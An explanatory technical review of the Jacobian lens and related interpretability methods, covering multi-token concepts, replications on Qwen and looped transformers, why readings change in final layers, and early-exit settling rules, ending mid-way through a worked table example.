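The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens, so a phrase such as "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and a reader has to guess that they belong together. If the lens lists "spider", "legs" and "eight", it doesn't show how the three are related. Some readings make no sense, and Anthropic's researchers don't know how often this happens.

Whether a concept has its own token depends on the vocabulary. In the Chinese model Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia found single tokens with meanings such as "what does this mean" and "this sentence". These tokens appeared after ambiguous text, including lines of poetry and crossword clues. When the researchers steered the model away from them, it missed puns and rhymes more often. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that similar concepts may go unnoticed in models with English vocabularies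 because they take several tokens to express.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, August 2026) extended the J-lens to concepts that span several tokens, with a method called Concept Lens. The method first takes high-ranking tokens from the J-lens and has the model complete each one with the original prompt in view, so that "black" might become "black hole". To check each candidate against the vector being read, it then inserts the candidate into a fixed text that asks the model to remember the concept and then states that Paris is the capital of France. The vectors in the sentence about Paris should now contain a trace of the concept. The method subtracts what these vectors normally contain, converts the trace to the layer being read, and compares its direction with that of the original vector.

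Gong and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that describes the boundary around a black hole without using the terms "black hole" or "event horizon". Llama-3.1-8B has to infer "black hole" to reach "event horizon". At layer 24, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth, while Concept Lens ranks "black hole" first.

The comparison used 2,400 fill-in prompts and five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. A lens succeeded on a prompt if the intended concept was among its top ten readings at any of the chosen middle layers. The average success rate was 36.6% for the J-lens and 54.5% for the R-lens, a variant designed to be more faithful in early layers. Template Lens, an earlier extension by Anthropic's researchers that uses a prepared list of concepts, reached 21.7%.

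Much of the difficulty is finding the right candidate. When Gong and colleagues added the correct concept to the candidates, the J-lens's success rate rose to 80–99%, depending on the model. Template Lens rose to 68–81%, because its original list had contained only about a quarter of the concepts. The new method's advantage therefore comes largely from better candidates.

The prompt is available to the model during the first stage, so the model could infer "black hole" from the text without using the vector. To guard against this, the second stage ignores the probability the model assigned to the completion. Gong and colleagues found further support by replacing one concept's direction with another's and counting how often the new answer entered the top ten while the old one dropped out. With the J-lens, this happened in 16% of trials in Qwen 3.6 27B and 59% in Llama-3.3-70B, compared with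 under 2% for random directions in every model. They acknowledge, however, that nobody knows for certain that a model represents the intended concept on the way to its answer, so the lens isn't necessarily wrong when it fails to show that concept.

### Other models

Nanda, Blank and Bhatia repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a J-lens based on only 25 prompts. The multilingual tests worked for both reading and intervening, and a test with misspelt words also worked. Swaps had only a weak effect on what the model reported. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because of errors in the experiment or because Qwen is the weaker model.

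The two-step questions seemed to work at first, but swapping the answer turned out to be more effective throughout than swapping the intermediate concept. Anthropic's researchers found the opposite in the layers that matter most for their argument. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and involved pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors are closely related. He still concludes that the core claims replicate. That seems generous for two-step reasoning in Qwen, where the explanation that the depth control made unlikely in Claude remains possible.

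*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments on the same Qwen model and on two looped transformers, which pass the vectors through the same layers several times. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times. Huginn-0125 has a few ordinary layers at the start and end, and between them a block of four layers that was repeated 16 times in these experiments. To apply the J-lens, Wang and Reid treated each pass through a layer as a separate layer.

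| Test | Claude models | Qwen 3.6 27B | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-0125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item: swapped item in the top five | 59–88% | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| Two-step questions: swap changes the answer | 54–70% | 52% | 29% | 6% |
| One swap across 16 kinds of question | 40% | 42% | 38% | 13% |

Qwen comes close to the Claude results here, but a successful swap can't by itself rule out overlap between France and Paris. Huginn's low scores are hard to interpret because it answered only 28% of the two-step questions correctly without any intervention.

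In the first third of Claude, J-lens readings are mostly noise. Anthropic's researchers can't tell whether those layers lack concepts that the model could put into words or whether the lens is too far from them to read them. Results from the looped model Ouro show that a lens can fail because of distance. A J-lens aimed at Ouro's final output returned only punctuation in the first three loops. When Wang and Reid aimed a separate lens at the end of each loop, they found "Italy" from the second loop onwards in a riddle about the currency of a country shaped like a boot. However, Ouro is trained so that the unembedding can read the vector at the end of every loop. Claude's early layers have no such target nearby, so the same remedy may not work there.

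Ouro also shows how a model can undo an intervention. Swaps in the second loop alone succeeded in 21% of cases, compared with 38% when Wang and Reid kept them in place through all the remaining loops. In many failures, the new answer rose at first, then fell back as later loops recomputed the original one.

Wang and Reid also argue that the J-lens can't detect a concept that isn't influencing the next token. This seems too strong, because J_l is a fixed average over many texts and later positions. A direction that usually affects the output therefore stays readable even when it has no effect in a particular text. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting after being told to concentrate on citrus fruits, and the J-lens showed "orange" in the middle of the word "crookedly". The argument does hold for directions that rarely influence the output in any text.

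Their claim about how to test a lens is better supported. In Qwen, they used the J-lens to carry vectors across 39 layers to the end of the model. The top token matched the model's final output only 2% of the time, yet "Italy" was still readable in the riddle. They conclude that agreement with the final output can't be used to judge whether a lens is usable at such distances. The J-lens also matched the output poorly in Sonnet 4.5, where it was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token and had a higher KL divergence from the output than the logit lens through most of the network.

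The forum post that reported a failed replication on the smallest GPT-2 measured the rank of the token that the model eventually predicts. A J-lens that works as intended should often rank that token low in the middle layers and rank intermediate concepts above it. The measure can show that the J-lens is no better than the logit lens at anticipating GPT-2's output, and it can expose a programming error, since all the lenses should agree in the last few layers. But it can't show whether GPT-2's middle layers contain intermediate concepts. Testing that would require questions that GPT-2 can answer and that have a known intermediate step, and a model with only 12 layers may not be able to answer many.

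## Why readings change in the final layers

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives layer-by-layer readings for the experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. At the token "ook" in "crookedly", intermediate layers show "fruit", "thoughts" and "imagine", and "orange" is the top reading over a range of layers. The final layers switch to "edly", the rest of the word. When the instruction is to work out 3² − 2 instead, the readings go from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven", and the final layers again show the next token, so someone who read only those layers would miss both the fruit and the calculation.

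### What training requires of the last layer

Training raises the probability of the token that comes next in the training text, and measures that probability only after the last layer. Later layers at the same position build on a middle-layer vector, and later positions can use it through attention. The model uses the vector after the last layer only to predict the next token, by normalising it and multiplying it by the unembedding W_U.

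At that point, a high score for "orange" could make the model write the wrong token. Suppose that a few layers before the end, the vector at "ook" gives "orange" a score of 6 and "edly" a score of 4. If these were the only two tokens, the model would write "crookorange" 88% of the time. To bring that below 1%, the remaining layers have to lower the score of "orange" or raise that of "edly" until "edly" leads by at least 4.6. They can do this without removing all information about "orange", so the switch to "edly" doesn't prove that the vector has lost it, and a probe on the last layer might still find it.

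If the training objective causes the switch, a model trained to predict the next token at several depths should be readable at each of them. Wang and Reid studied two looped models that allow this comparison. Training for Ouro-2.6B scored a prediction at the end of each of its four loops. The logit lens's top token matched the actual next token in 1% to 7% of cases in the middle of a loop and in 64% to 71% at the ends of the loops. Training for Huginn-0125 scored only the final output but varied the number of loops, so almost any loop could be the last. The lens was right in 15% to 25% of cases throughout its repeated layers. In Qwen 3.6 27B, an ordinary transformer, the lens was right in at most 9% of cases between layers 8 and 40. These results fit the training explanation, although the three models also differ in other ways.

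### Agreement that holds by construction

At the last layer, a vocabulary readout has to match the model's output. The logit lens there is the model's own output formula. The Jacobian lens gives the same result because the derivative of the last vector with respect to itself is the identity matrix. Averaging over later positions only rescales this matrix, and the normalisation removes the scale. The tuned lens has nothing left to correct. A perfect match at the last layer can show that the code works, but it is no evidence that the method can read any other layer. A match at the layers just before it is nearly as uninformative, because the model has only one or two more additions to make.

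When a lens's scores match the model's output more closely at later layers, only the match well before the last layer is evidence that the lens works. In the test where Sonnet 4.5 had to name an item in a category, Anthropic's researchers compared the J-lens scores of ten candidate answers with the model's output scores just before it answered. The correlation grew stronger at later layers, but it would reach 1 at the last layer however poor the method was.

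A late rise in the logit lens's accuracy also doesn't show when the model's next token was determined. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the logit lens with another lens in two 32-billion-parameter models. The other lens ranked the model's eventual token first in about 20% of cases from the first layer onwards, while the logit lens almost never did so until the final phase. Some of these tokens were probably easy to guess from the current one. Even so, much of the information that determines the next token can be present long before W_U can decode it.

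### Three ranges of layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's researchers divide Sonnet 4.5's layers into an early "sensory" range, a middle "workspace" range and a late "motor" range. The middle range runs from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth, and J-lens readings there are coherent and not yet dominated by the next token. The researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, so these boundaries are accurate to about four percentage points, and only two of the sampled layers lie beyond 92%.

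The division comes first from the similarity between layers. For each layer, the researchers recorded how similar every pair of J-lens vectors is, such as those for "orange" and "lemon". Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two such tables, K and M, after centring them:

CKA = ⟨K, M⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖M‖)

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, so CKA is a cosine similarity between the two tables. It equals 1 when the tokens have the same relations to one another at both layers, even if all the vectors have rotated. In Sonnet 4.5, the comparison produced three blocks of similar layers: the first third, a long middle block and a small late one.

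Four more measures describe what happens at the boundaries:

- Next-token accuracy is the share of positions at which one of the lens's top few tokens is also the model's top prediction.
- Excess kurtosis measures how far a few tokens stand out from the rest. It is the average fourth power of the scores' deviations from their mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3. For 10,000 scores that follow a bell curve, it is zero. If five of them lie ten standard deviations above the mean, it rises to about 4.3.
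- Persistence is the rate at which the same token stays on top at nearby positions, compared with shuffled positions. A topic such as citrus fruit can stay on top for a whole sentence, whereas the next token usually changes at every position.
- Dimensionality is the fraction of the vector's dimensions needed to account for a given share of the variation among the J-lens vectors.

| Measure | First third | Middle range | Last few layers |
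|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token accuracy | Mostly near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| Excess kurtosis | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Persistence | Near chance | Highest | Falls towards chance |
| Dimensionality | Low | High | Rises again |

The agreement between these measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all depend on the same matrices J_l. Near the final layer, the J-lens turns into the logit lens, so next-token accuracy has to rise, and persistence has to fall because successive tokens differ.

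The high persistence in the middle layers may also be partly due to the lens. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, 2026) derives that the method favours directions along which a small change grows from layer to layer, stays roughly constant across positions and has a consistent effect in different contexts. A lens that favours these directions will tend to detect persistent content if there is any. It doesn't detect it everywhere, however, since persistence is near chance in the first third of the layers.

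The boundaries may be less distinct in other models. Anthropic's researchers found more gradual transitions in some, and note that sampling only some layers makes the changes look sharper than they are. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda reports four or five overlapping bands in Qwen 3.6 27B and remains unconvinced by some details of the layer structure. Other researchers have nevertheless begun to reuse the range. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) averages its J-lens readings over the layers between 38% and 92% of another model's depth. Fixing the range in advance prevents researchers from picking whichever layers give the best result, but it assumes that the two models are organised alike.

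### The early boundary

As Anthropic's researchers acknowledge, the boundary at 38% may be an artefact of the lens's distance from its target.

Wang and Reid found a clear case of distance producing a false trend. They first read Huginn with lenses aimed at the ends of only four of its 16 loops, and concepts seemed to accumulate as the loops went on. When they gave every loop its own lens, the number of readable concepts stayed nearly level through most of the repeated layers, which showed that the gradual build-up had come from the lenses. The number more than doubled in the ordinary layers at the end, which prepare the output, and this increase was not an effect of the lenses.

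To check the early boundary in Sonnet 4.5 without the lens, Anthropic's researchers gave the model ambiguous words. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and followed them with a blend of two countries' token vectors, in which a share α came from country A and the rest from country B. At each layer they then measured where the resulting vector h_α lay between the vectors for pure B (h_0) and pure A (h_1):

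share of A = ((h_α − h_0) · (h_1 − h_0)) / ‖h_1 − h_0‖²

In the early layers, this share matched the blend, so a word that was 40% country A stayed roughly 40% of the way towards it. From about 38% of the way through the model, the vector was close to one country or the other, and it switched abruptly between them at some value of α. This held across 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences.

Something in the model itself probably changes near the early boundary, but that doesn't mean the earlier layers contain no concepts. When the word was an unmixed country name, it appeared in the J-lens after only a few layers, while for blends, neither country was readable until about 38% of the way through the model.

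### The late boundary in other models

Wang and Reid counted the combinations of layer and position at which a token's J-lens vector was strongly present in Qwen 3.6 27B. For a prompt about sport, sport-related words that the model never wrote were strongly present at 123 combinations in the middle layers and none in the last eight layers, where the words it did write still had 116. But when the model answered a question about what the largest land animal eats, unwritten words such as "mammal" and "vegetation" were still strongly present at 37 combinations near the end, compared with 112 for written words. The late layers therefore don't always remove unwritten concepts, and the zero for sport partly reflects the threshold for counting a word as strongly present.

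Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested 12 models from eight families without using a lens. They gave the models words that are normally one token, such as "advanced", both whole and in two pieces. After "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 7B made nearly the same predictions as after the whole word. After "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". At every layer, Busigin and Pinter calculated the cosine similarity between the vectors for the split word and the whole word, then checked how well it tracked the similarity of the models' predictions.

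In all 12 models, the correlation rose with depth, peaked at about 95% and fell sharply at the last layer. In Llama 2 7B, it was strongest at the next-to-last of the 32 layers, where the correlation between cosine similarity and the KL divergence of the predictions was −0.86. (It is negative because similar vectors go with a small divergence.)

This drop can occur even though the last vector completely determines the output, because cosine similarity gives every direction the same weight and the unembedding doesn't. In the toy model with "Rome" and "Paris", for example, two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.87 had different top words. Following Belrose and colleagues, Busigin and Pinter attribute the drop to the reshaping of the vector for next-token prediction. Their results support a late boundary in many architectures, but aren't evidence about unspoken concepts such as "orange", because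 they measured next-token prediction itself.

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, found a change much earlier, about two thirds of the way through the layers. They gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters 144 questions of the form "Four months from March is" and tried two interventions at each layer. One shifted the vector at "March" towards that of another month, and the other shifted the vector at the last position towards the average for questions with a different answer. Shifting the vector at the month had the larger effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and shifting the vector at the last position had the larger effect in the last third.

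Part of this switch depends on position rather than depth. Once attention has carried "March" to the last position, changing the vector at "March" is too late to affect the answer, whatever form the information takes. Waldis, Choshen and colleagues found a similar division between positions in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing* (2026). They asked models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and trained probes to predict the correct answer. Probe accuracy on the answer tokens tracked the models' own accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.62), but probe accuracy on the sentence did not (−0.15). A reading taken at the answer tokens is therefore likely to be closer to the model's output than one taken at the question.

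Haim and McNamee also compared vectors from 1,000 Wikipedia passages. In the last third of the layers, the angle between two vectors increasingly reflected how much the model's predictions differed, while the straight-line distance, which also depends on the vectors' lengths, did not. We should expect this at the very end, because the final normalisation removes the vector's length before the unembedding. The pattern's appearance a third of the way from the end is more informative. The same was true of the month questions, where changing only the direction of the last position's vector shifted the answer in those layers, but changing only its length did not shift it at any layer.

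These findings are compatible with a boundary at 92% in Claude, because a vector may already point towards the answer while it still contains other concepts. The vector at "ook" presumably does this when "orange" ranks first. But Haim and McNamee's interventions covered only one kind of question, so the two-thirds mark may not apply to other tasks.

If the late layers adapt the vector to the next token, their output should be less useful for other purposes. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used the vectors from every layer as general-purpose descriptions of texts in 32 tasks, including classification, clustering and reranking. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer, often one near the middle, did better than the last layer. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%. The pattern also appeared in Mamba, a non-transformer model, so attention alone can't explain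 it.

The comparison slightly favours the intermediate layers, because there are dozens of them and only one last layer. This advantage is unlikely to explain a 16% gain, or good results near the middle in several architectures. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026), which covers 31 models and 30 tasks, also finds differences between models that are not visible from the last layer alone.

### Later layers that change the answer

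Besides putting an answer into words, late layers can replace a better answer with a worse one, as Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) showed in *Overthinking the Truth*. They gave 11 models classification tasks with up to 40 worked examples. The examples' labels were either all correct or all wrong in a consistent way, such as labelling every vegetable "sport". They used the logit lens to read each model's leading label at every layer.

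In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and incorrect examples. The two curves then separated at what Halawi and colleagues call critical layers. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on nearly all the tasks. With incorrect examples, accuracy declined from there on. To find out which part of the later layers was responsible, they switched off different parts of GPT-J after layer 16 and averaged the accuracy over 14 tasks:

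| Parts switched off after layer 16 | Incorrect examples | Correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Everything | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Attention only | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Feed-forward blocks only | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Attention accounts for almost all of the loss. Halawi and colleagues traced much of it to heads (the separate units within an attention block) that copy labels from earlier examples. Removing five of them, about 1% of the total, closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect examples. Switching off everything helped much less in two other models, with gains of 2.7 points in GPT-2 XL and 0.9 in GPT-NeoX.

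Halawi and colleagues conjectured that the model knows the right answer but imitates the wrong one. This is too strong for GPT-J as a whole, because even without its late layers its accuracy was only 47.7%, well below the 65.5% it reached with correct examples. The middle layers gave the right answer more often than the output did, but they were still often wrong.

Belrose and colleagues later extended this finding with the tuned lens. More recently, *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) used a large set of questions to measure the layer at which a model's answer becomes available at the last token position.

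### When to read late

Readings near the end are best for studying what the model will output. A researcher who only wants the next token can get it exactly by running the remaining layers, with little extra computation. A late vector is more useful for comparing or changing predictions. Busigin and Pinter chose the next-to-last layer for their main measurements because similarity between vectors there closely tracks similarity between predictions. A researcher who wanted to directly change the answer to one of Haim and McNamee's month questions would intervene at the last position in the last third of the layers.

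The last layers are a poor place to look for unspoken intermediate steps, and some researchers leave them out. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) omits the final two layers from its attention maps on the grounds that they reflect forming the output rather than reasoning, although its main result also appears when they are included. Omitting two layers would not always be enough, since the unspoken sport words in Qwen were missing from the last eight.

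## Deciding at which layer a reading has settled

A researcher who leaves out the last few layers still has dozens to choose from. One option is to follow a readout from layer to layer and use it where it stops changing. The rules for recognising that point come mostly from engineering work on early exit, which saves computation by stopping a model before its last layer. If a model already has the right next token at layer 12 of 32, a program can output it there and skip the other 20 layers.

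An early-exit rule must decide at each layer whether to stop, without seeing the later layers, and it succeeds if the output is as good as the full model's. Someone who only wants to interpret a run can compute all the layers and then measure the settling depth, the first layer after which the reading stays within a set distance of its final value. But agreement with the final output may be the wrong goal for interpretation, because an intermediate step can appear and vanish before the reading settles.

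### Confidence and stability

In the table, p_l is the readout's distribution at layer l, h_l is the vector at that layer, and τ is a chosen threshold. If no layer meets the condition, the model runs through its final layer.

| Signal | Stop at the first layer l where |
|---|---|
| Top-token probability | max p_l(x) ≥ τ |
| Entropy | −Σ p_l(x) log p_l(x) ≤ τ |
| Margin | highest logit − second-highest logit ≥ τ |
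| Patience | the top token is the same at all of the last k layers |
| KL divergence | D(p_l ‖ p_(l−1)) ≤ τ |
| Cosine similarity | cos(h_l, h_(l−1)) ≥ τ |

Probability, entropy and margin measure how confident a reading is, while patience, KL divergence and cosine similarity measure whether it is still changing. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) draws the same distinction and lists PABEE (2020) as the representative patience method. Cosine similarity takes the least compute because it is the only one of the six that doesn't use the unembedding.

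Designers also combine the signals. *RKSC* (2026) uses entropy for both purposes:

1. Run the model up to a minimum layer.
2. Project the vector at the last token onto the vocabulary and compute the entropy H_l.
3. Stop if H_l < θ and |H_l − H_(l−1)| < ε. Otherwise run the next layer and repeat step 2.

*LEAP* (2026) compares the text's average vector at one layer with its average vector k layers earlier, so that many small changes in the same direction can add up to a detectable change.

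Settling depth needs a distance from the last layer. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence:

JSD(p_l, p_L) = ½ D(p_l ‖ m) + ½ D(p_L ‖ m), with m = ½(p_l + p_L)

A token has settled once the divergence is small enough, and the paper uses the share of tokens that settle late as a measure of how hard the model is working. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same divergence but sets a separate threshold for each architecture, so a depth of 70% in one model may not mean the same as 70% in another.

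The layer at which a reading appears to settle also depends on the signal used. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) defines settling by the top token alone. In most of its six models the top token settled late, but the entropy of the readings had already dropped sharply in the middle layers. A rule based on entropy would tend to place settling there, at a confident reading that later layers replace.

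### Thresholds with a guarantee

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, introduced a way to choose the threshold with a statistical guarantee. Their method, CALM, takes a tolerance δ and an error probability ε from the user and looks for a threshold such that

P(E[D(Y_early, Y_full)] ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − ε

Here D is a measure between 0 and 1 of how much the early-exit text differs from the full model's text. CALM tries thresholds from the strictest downwards. For each one it measures the average difference, Ê, on n calibration prompts and computes a p-value. The simplest version, for Ê below δ, is

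p = e^(−2n(δ − Ê)²)

The search continues while p ≤ ε and keeps the last threshold that passed. With n = 500, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, a threshold with a measured difference of 0.04 passes (p = 0.027). A threshold with a difference of 0.05 fails (p = 0.082), even though it is also within the tolerance δ, because the calibration prompts may have been easier than average.

Schuster and colleagues tested three signals on a version of Google's T5 with eight decoder layers. At δ = 0.1, the average number of layers per token was:

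| Signal | Summarising news | English to French | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the top two probabilities | 5.73 | 3.35 | 1.65 |
| Trained classifier | 7.16 | 5.50 | 2.59 |
| Cosine similarity | 8.00 | 7.68 | 2.00 |

Using the cosine similarity between successive layers' vectors to decide when to stop saved no computation on summarization. On the same task, an oracle that stopped at the first layer whose top token matched the full model's needed only 1.53 layers on average, with almost no loss of quality. The vectors evidently keep changing long after the top token matches the full model's.

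The guarantee covers the average difference from the full model on prompts like those used for calibration. It does not cover individual tokens or what a layer represents. Schuster and colleagues also trained their model to predict the next word from every decoder layer, which most language models are not trained to do.

### Learned gates and simple rules in looped transformers

Looped transformers suit this kind of test because the same unembedding can follow every loop. Some of them have a learned gate, a small component that gives a probability e_t of stopping at loop t if the model hasn't stopped before. The overall probability of stopping at loop t is then

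q_t = e_t (1 − e_1)(1 − e_2)…(1 − e_(t−1))

and the model stops when q_1 + … + q_t reaches a threshold. During training, q_t also sets the weight of the prediction error at loop t. The gate therefore influences which loops learn to give good answers, as well as where the model stops.

Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, separated these two roles. They trained some small models with a gate and others with fixed weights for each loop, then applied simple stopping rules to the fixed-weight models. The fixed weights favoured early loops, with 30% on the first, and the gated models were trained towards the same weighting. The task was arithmetic modulo 23 with up to ten operations, and the models could run a block of four layers up to six times. They used separate sets of 50,000 expressions for training, choosing thresholds and testing. The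 table gives the average number of loops needed to reach a given accuracy, over three training runs.

| Training and stopping rule | 95% accuracy | 98% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, same number of loops for every input | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| Fixed weights, margin rule | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Linear gate | 2.80 | Never reached |
| Gate with a small neural network | 3.58 | Never reached |

Entropy and top-token probability did as well as the margin. To test whether the gates were the problem, Popescu and colleagues froze the trained models and fitted new gates. The new gates worked well on the fixed-weight model but brought no improvement on the model trained with a gate. The main problem was therefore how joint training had changed the vectors.

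The stability signals did worse in this task. In one fixed-weight model, stopping based on top-token probability took 1.26 loops on average and kept accuracy at 100%. Stopping based on KL divergence between successive loops took 2.32 loops. Using the length of the change in the vector took 5.80 of the 6 loops, and checking it made the model slower than running all the loops. This last signal was also the least related to difficulty. In the models with equal weights for all loops, entropy and margin had a rank correlation of 1.00 with the number of operations in a problem, while the change in the vector had a correlation of 0.35.

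The contrast was much weaker in Ouro, whose developers had trained it with a gate. Popescu and colleagues compared the gate with the best simple rule in 12 cases, covering two sizes of Ouro on six benchmarks. The simple rule was more accurate in five and used fewer loops in seven, but did both in only three. In eight of the 12, the simple rule chosen on validation data was based on the vectors, like the rules that had failed at arithmetic. Most of the accuracy differences were under one percentage point, so these results don't establish a best signal for Ouro.

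Which method saves more loops can also depend on how the thresholds are chosen. Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, compared the gate of Ouro-1.4B with a probe trained to predict whether the current answer would survive all the later loops. The first rule chose the thresholds that saved the most loops while losing at most one percentage point of accuracy on development data. On 4,750 new questions, the gate then saved 35.9% of the loops and the probe 33.7%. When the upper confidence bound on the loss also had to stay below one point, the probe saved more than the gate, 23.9% against 18.6%. The first rule looks unreliable, since its thresholds lost more than one point on the new questions in five of six cases.

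Under the stricter rule, the trained probe had no demonstrable advantage over the KL divergence between successive loops, which needs no training. On Social IQa, a benchmark left out of development, the probe lost 3.3 points. Pagadala calculated all the savings from complete runs. The gate in the released version of Ouro saves no computation, because the model runs every loop and then selects one to read.

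In looped models, the output distribution can still change substantially after the top token has settled. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) found that 76% to 89% of answer tokens in Ouro and two other looped models already had their final top token after the first loop, but 73% to 88% of the total change in the output distribution came after that point. Recording only the top token would therefore miss most of the change.

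### What agreement with the full model can hide

Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, tested early exit in ordinary transformers. He fitted a map like those in the tuned lens at layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and let the model output a token there if the token's probability was above a threshold. An early token counted as acceptable if it was among the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the full model's probability.

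For each of seven kinds of prompt, Kaplan then found the lowest threshold at which 90% of the early tokens were acceptable. The threshold was 0.30 for arithmetic word problems and 0.98 for explanations in Chinese. At these thresholds, 96% of the arithmetic tokens could exit halfway through the model, but only 8% of the Chinese ones could. Explanations of the same topics in English needed a threshold of 0.89. The higher threshold for Chinese is consistent with what Wendler and colleagues found, that Llama-2 settles on the output language late.

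The confidence test takes a lot of computation because it multiplies the vector by the whole unembedding. This takes as much computation as five layers in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.4 layers in a 7-billion-parameter model. With a threshold of 0.85, the larger model ran an estimated 1.13 to 1.38 times as fast, depending on the prompts, and timings on a laptop came close to these estimates.

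Kaplan also checked whether the answers to 60 new arithmetic problems were correct:

| Model | All layers | Early exit, threshold 0.7 | Early exit, threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 12 | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | 28 | 40 |

Both thresholds are much stricter than the 0.30 that had seemed safe for arithmetic in the smallest of these models. In Qwen2.5-7B at a threshold of 0.7, 87% of the early choices on arithmetic were acceptable, the highest rate among the seven kinds of prompt. But this rate can hide a wrong result, because perhaps five of the roughly 200 tokens in an answer carry the result. The test is also most lenient at digits, where precision matters most, because many digits are plausible as the next token. In one answer about a car that had travelled 75 miles, the model wrote "Miles: 1000".

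Average agreement between a readout and the output has the same weakness for interpretation. A lens could match the model on nearly all punctuation and stock phrases and still fail at the few positions where the answer is decided, so a study should report those positions separately.

Other recent results suggest that early exit saves few layers in ordinary models. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) gave their stopping rule access to the final layer, so that it could stop at the first layer similar enough to the final one. When they let accuracy fall by up to five percentage points, they could skip at most 7.3% of the layers in any of six models, and under 0.2% in Llama 3 8B. They conclude that newer models have fewer redundant layers.

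However, Wei and colleagues applied the unembedding directly to the intermediate vectors, so part of the shortfall may come from the coordinates changing from layer to layer. Kaplan found that direct projection from the middle of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gave an acceptable token at most 1.4% of the time, while a fitted map gave one 61% to 78% of the time.

### Wrong answers settle only slightly later

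If a model needed more layers for questions it was unsure about, settling depth could warn of errors. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, tested this with the tuned lens on five models and 11 multiple-choice datasets. They used the prediction depth, the layer at which the model's final answer becomes the top one and stays there:

depth = min { l : top(p_j) = top(p_L) for every j ≥ l }

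They treated wrong answers as the cases in which the model was uncertain. The probability of the chosen answer jumped at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong, but afterwards it reached a lower level when the answer was wrong.

Wrong answers tend to settle later, but the correlation between prediction depth and being wrong is too weak to identify them individually. Kim and colleagues report in their summary that 80% of the correlations are below 0.3 and 97% are above zero. In their table, which has 85 entries because some datasets appear in several versions, the figures are 68% and 95%. At the highest correlation, 0.484, depth accounts for about 23% of the variation; at 0.3, it accounts for 9%.

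The tendency was stronger on datasets where a model did well, though this trend was statistically significant in only two of the five models. Kim and colleagues suggest that more capable models may learn to use their layers more flexibly, but the evidence for this is thin because the larger models showed no significant trend.

### A stable reading can still be wrong

Cosine similarity can stay close to 1 while the top token changes. If a vector has length 100 and the next layer adds an update of length 10 at right angles to it, the new length is √(100² + 10²) = 100.5, so the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is 100/100.5 = 0.995. A rule that stops when the similarity exceeds 0.99 would stop here, even if the update changed the top token.

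If the vector has 4,096 numbers, RMSNorm with learned factors of 1 scales it to a length of √4,096 = 64, with a component of about 6.4 in the direction of the update. Suppose "Paris" led "Rome" by 3 logits before the update, and the row for "Rome" in W_U minus the row for "Paris" has a component of 1 in that direction. "Rome" then leads by 3.4 after the update, and the probability of "Paris", considering only these two words, falls from 95% to 3%. This agrees with Kaplan's measurements on the 0.5-billion-parameter model, where the similarity between neighbouring layers was no better than chance at picking out the tokens that could safely leave early.

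Rules that watch the top token have a different problem. Take the prompt "The currency of the country where Mount Fuji stands is the" and an invented model with six layers and three candidate tokens:

| Layer | "country" | "Japan" | "yen" | KL divergence from the previous layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | – |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
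| 4 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.34 |

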